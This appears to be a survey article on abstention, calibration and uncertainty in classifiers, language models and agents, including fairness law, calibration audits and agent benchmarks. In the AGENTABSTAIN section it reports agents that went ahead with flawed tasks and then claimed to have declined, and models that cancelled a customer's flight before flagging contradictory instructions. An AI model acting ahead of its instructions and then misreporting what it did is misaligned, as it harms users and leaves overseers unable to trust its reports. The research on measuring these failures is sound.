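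*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a model can abstain on small subgroups merely because it has little data about them. In those cases, its method makes predictions that are consistent with the larger groups containing the subgroup, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This keeps most of the abstentions from falling on small groups, but a small group that differs from the larger one could get wrong answers instead.

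Unequal abstention may also be illegal. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) apply the UK's Equality Act to hypothetical systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. An uncertainty threshold is a neutral rule, but if it sends more applicants from one ethnic group to manual review, those applicants wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this counts as a particular disadvantage even if some of them eventually get their loans.

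The lender could still defend the threshold, but would need evidence that abstaining reduces errors and that no less discriminatory method would suffice. Sargeant and colleagues name three alternatives: recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, and showing the uncertain prediction with a warning. Setting separate thresholds by race or sex could itself be direct discrimination, for which the Act allows almost no justification.

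They prefer the warning because everyone then goes through the same process and the reviewer still has the model's information. They admit that it may not improve decisions, and cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues also did worse when they saw wrong predictions than when the system withheld them, although those predictions carried no warning. The warning is legally safer, but it could therefore lead to more errors.

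### Auditing for faked uncertainty

Unequal abstention can also be deliberate. Rabanser shows that an operator can make a model abstain on a chosen group while barely changing its overall accuracy. A lender could then send unwanted applicants into a slow review without recording a refusal, and a regulator who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

As a safeguard, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, propose an audit of the model's calibration. Faked doubt leaves a trace, because the model is right about the affected people far more often than its confidence implies. The difficulty is that a company won't usually hand over its model, and an auditor can't simply trust the confidence scores that it reports. The audit gets around this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.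 It has four steps:

1. The operator commits to a model, which fixes it for the audit without showing it to the auditor.
2. The operator runs the model on labelled reference records and proves that the resulting scores came from it.
3. The protocol groups the answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers.
4. The auditor learns only whether every difference is within an agreed tolerance.

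The auditor can supply the reference records, which stops the operator from choosing easy ones. Letting the operator supply them takes less work but requires trusting it. Either way, the proof covers only the model used in the audit. Customers would need a similar proof with the decisions they receive to know that the operator used the same model for them.

The table compares unaltered models with versions that their operator altered to show false uncertainty about one group. Calibration error is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fourth column covers only answers at the confidence level that the false uncertainty produced.

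| Task | Average calibration error, honest | Average calibration error, faked | Error at the affected confidence level | Time per record | Data sent per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 seconds | 2.8 MB |
| Income | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 seconds | 4.8 MB |
| Age from face images | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 seconds | under 1.27 GB |

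Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all four cases, so an accuracy check would not have detected any of them. The average calibration error can also mislead, because a small group has little effect on it. Only about 2% of the credit records belonged to the affected group, so the audit checks each confidence level separately. The honest face-image model had a larger average error than the dishonest credit model, so an auditor can't use the same tolerance for every system.

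On the laptop that Rabanser and colleagues used, an audit with 1,000 records would take seven minutes for the credit data and almost four days for the face images, which would also require sending more than a terabyte of data. The face-image figures are estimates, as are those for CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest spreading the work over several machines or using fewer reference records. But fewer records would include fewer people from any small group, and the audit depends on having enough of them. When the researchers removed members of the affected group from the reference data, the faked uncertainty became much harder to detect, so an auditor needs some idea of whom an operator might want to exclude.

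Failing the audit doesn't prove intent, because models are often miscalibrated by poor training or changes in the data. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. The failure is useful to know about even if it was accidental, since a hospital would still want to fix an error of that size.

Passing the audit also doesn't show that the model abstains on the right cases. A calibrated model can still rank cases poorly, and the audit pools everyone who has the same confidence score. Suppose an honest lender's model gives 80% confidence to 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and is right about 95 of the younger ones and 65 of the older ones. It is right about 160 of the 200, or 80%, so it passes. With a threshold of 85%, it would abstain on all 200, including the younger applicants it could have assessed well, and with a threshold of 75%, it would answer for all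 of them, including the older applicants, 35 of whom it gets wrong. Auditing each group separately would reveal this, if the reference data include age and the auditor thinks to check it.

A model can be calibrated within each group and still abstain far more often on one of them. If a lender has collected little data on recent immigrants, its model could be genuinely uncertain about them, pass the audit and send most of them to manual review. On Sargeant and colleagues' reading of the Equality Act, this could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group, whether or not the lender intended it.

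## Language models and agents: answering, hedging or abstaining

Abstention is harder to define and train for language models and agents than for classifiers. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so it is easy to see whether it answered and how confident it was. A language model writes free text, which can answer a question, decline it or do something in between. An agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a booking system, can also do damage before there is any sign that it should have stopped.

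### Four responses to one question

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the code to the medicine cupboard. Apart from simply giving the code, the assistant has four options:

| Response | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | "I don't know the current code." | The answer is too likely to be wrong |
| Safety refusal | "I can't share that code." | Answering could do harm |
| Hedging | "I think it's 4471, but it may have changed." | The answer is doubtful but may still help |
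| Asking for clarification | "Which ward's cupboard do you mean?" | The question has more than one possible answer |

Only the first reply is abstention in Rabanser's sense. An assistant that refuses on safety grounds may still have the right code. A hedged reply gives the nurse a code to try, so it counts towards coverage. A clarifying question postpones the decision until the nurse replies.

Researchers distinguish answering, hedging and abstaining in different ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, count a clarifying question as abstention, but not a hedge from an agent that then goes ahead with the task. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, counts any stated probability as an answer, even one close to 50%, so the two papers' abstention rates measure different things.

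### Why language models guess

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses gets the higher score, so developers who optimise for the score end up with models that guess.

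If each error costs 3 points, the same guess earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2,

and abstaining is better. The break-even point is a 75% chance of being right, which is Chow's rule on a different scale. A right answer is now worth 4 points more than a wrong one and 1 point more than abstaining, so *c* = 1/4 and the threshold is 0.75. Accuracy-only grading makes abstaining as costly as an error, so *c* = 1 and the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions, which tells the model how confident it needs to be. This helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right.

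Training models to reason step by step has not stopped them from answering when they should abstain, and may have made the problem worse. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer directly, for example because the answer is unknown, or because the question lacks information or rests on a false premise. They found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. A likely cause is that such training usually rewards correct final answers, which encourages guessing, as accuracy-only grading does.

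Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On the firm's AA-Omniscience test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%. But the spread shows that a strong model doesn't have to guess often.

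### Training a small model to defer

Rabanser has also worked on training models to defer. Companies can save money by running a small model first and passing only the hard inputs to a larger one, but this fails when the small model is confident in its wrong answers. *Gatekeeper* (2025), by Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, describes a way to fine-tune the small model so that its confidence separates the two kinds of input:

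1. Check whether the small model's current answer to each training example is right.
2. If it is right, train the model to give that answer a higher probability.
3. If it is wrong, train the model to spread its probability evenly over all the possible answers.

The quantity that training minimises is

α × (loss on right answers) + (1 − α) × (loss on wrong answers),

where the developer chooses α between 0 and 1. If the model gives a wrong answer to a four-option question with 70% confidence, training pushes that confidence towards 25%. For generated text, the method treats each token (a word or part of one) as a separate prediction.

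A low α makes deferral more accurate but the small model's answers less accurate, because the small model stops learning the right answers to questions it missed. Unlike most recalibration methods, this training can change which inputs rank highest. It improved deferral on image, language and combined image-and-text tasks. It does not help with inputs that the larger model also gets wrong, so the larger model needs its own way of abstaining.

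### Agents' confidence in their own work

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and five Princeton colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA's 165 questions require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

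Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions and made tools fail. They scored the agents on consistency, robustness, safety and predictability. To measure predictability, they asked each agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100 after each task. They chose self-rating because companies rarely give customers access to a model's internal probabilities.

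The 15 models were:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The newest one is from May 2026. In late November the team's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still covered only 15 agents, so it had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5.

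Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Calibration was one of the measures that improved. The table shows three of the models. Its figures come from the dashboard's GAIA page, *Benchmark*, and its pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The calibration score is 1 minus the calibration error, so higher is better. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

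| Model | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: calibration | GAIA: ranking | τ-bench: accuracy | τ-bench: calibration | τ-bench: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was almost five times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku and far better calibrated, but hardly better at ranking. Across all 15 models, GAIA ranking scores ran from 0.57 to 0.80, and the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, had the lowest. A user of that agent would have a fair idea how often it fails but little idea which answers to check. Rabanser and his co-authors suggest that the open web makes failures harder to anticipate, whereas τ-bench has a limited set of actions and a simulated customer whose replies may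 reveal mistakes. Another possibility is that better agents have stopped failing on the obviously hard questions, so their remaining failures look much like successes.

The researchers also plotted accuracy against coverage to see what would happen if agents withheld their least confident work. On GAIA, most models improved modestly. The researchers report that most curves on τ-bench looked no better than random, with modest gains only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's ranking score of 0.72, though with 26 tasks neither result is very precise.

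Those curves are the closest the study comes to measuring abstention. The dashboard's *Key Findings* page lists "abstention" in its description for search engines, but the page itself reports no such measure. The *Methodology* page defines a risk-coverage score, which compares an agent's ranking with a perfect one and a random one, but leaves it out of the overall score, and the leaderboard has no column for it. Both the score and the curves use confidence ratings given after the task, which is early enough to hold back a doubtful answer but too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued.

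The study is also limited to two benchmarks with one agent design for each, and a different design could change the results. For models that allow it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. This may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. An agent that confidently gives the right answer also looks overconfident if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Removing the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks improved predictability more than it improved any other dimension.

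### Deciding when to rely on an agent

The paper's recommendations for deployment depend on whether a person checks the agent's work. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but a customer-service agent's refund takes effect without review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. Rabanser and his co-authors suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into production, and keep records of failures as airlines do. They also want benchmarks to repeat tasks under changing conditions, and developers to optimise for reliability directly.

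The researchers accept in an appendix that an agent that never fails is perfectly reliable and would not need any of this, but they answer that current agents are far from perfect and that new benchmarks get harder as agents improve. Two agents with the same accuracy can also fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, its owner can send that work elsewhere, but this is impossible if the failures change from run to run.

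In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think accuracy must reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern for high-stakes work without supervision. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. They add that they could be wrong.

The reply is convincing for high-stakes work, but the required accuracy depends on the cost of an error. Suppose every task has a 1% chance of failure. If human review costs 2% as much as an error, then under Chow's rule the agent should do every task itself. If review costs only 0.1% as much, a person should check every task. Predicting failures is most valuable when some tasks are much riskier than others.

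### Stopping before it is too late

Liu and colleagues test whether agents stop before doing something they shouldn't. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has a sound task and a version of it with a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a failed tool. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the sound version and explicitly declines or asks a question on the changed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%.

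Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the altered ones. Success on the sound version of a task did not predict abstention on the altered version, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative.

On the altered tasks, the attempts ended in four ways:

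| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Held back and explicitly declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back without explaining | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last outcome is the rarest and the most dangerous, because the user believes that nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Agents were no more careful with tasks that involved changing something than with tasks that only asked for information. When the problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it.

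These results are limited because each model attempted each task once, language models generated the tasks, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the responses. Three human annotators checked 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them well designed. More importantly, the benchmark differs from Rabanser's work because its altered tasks are defective for every agent. It does not test whether an agent abstains on a sound task that it is likely to get wrong, so an agent could score well and still predict its own errors poorly.

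### When data makes a guess look informed

In Aggarwal's preprint, twelve models received questions that no one can answer reliably, such as whether an asset's price will be higher in a few weeks. They could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators.

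To test whether the panel's data mattered, Aggarwal replaced its numbers with figures for the same asset from other dates. In this second experiment, models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data and 36.8% with a full panel of false data. The full panel made models answer more often whether or not its data were true. However, three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the increase. Four other models never answered, three answered almost every time, and the full panel had little effect on the remaining two.

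The scoring overstates the problem, because many of the answers were close to 50%, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance. In the first experiment, counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% would cut the full-panel figure from 54.0% to 7.5%. Even so, anyone who relied on the answers would have done better to assume 50% every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.250 rather than 0.281.

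The models could often recognise the problem when prompted to look for it. Telling them to judge first whether the question was answerable cut the answer rate with a full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 artificial examples, mostly about dice, coins and timers. With the full panel, it then gave a probability in none of the 40 original cases. But when the response format left no room for reasoning, the model from some training runs could no longer tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Although no search can find a future price, the model often searched the web instead of declining.

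### Asking, searching and explaining

In his thesis, Rabanser concedes that language models and agents need to do more than abstain when they are uncertain. He says they should also try to reduce their uncertainty, by asking the user or searching for more information, and express any remaining uncertainty in more detail than a single score can.

An agent can't choose among these options from a single score. The hospital assistant might have 50% confidence in a code because there are two cupboards, because the code may have changed since its records were updated, or both. It can resolve the first doubt by asking the nurse and the second by checking the current records. Neither would help an agent asked to predict next month's share price, so it should decline or report the odds.

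The best way to convey the remaining uncertainty is still an open question. In the agent study, Rabanser and his co-authors list percentages, labels such as "low confidence" and clarifying questions as options, and call for user studies to find out which lead people to rely on agents appropriately. They also suggest testing whether people judge an agent better from its measured record on similar tasks than from its stated confidence.
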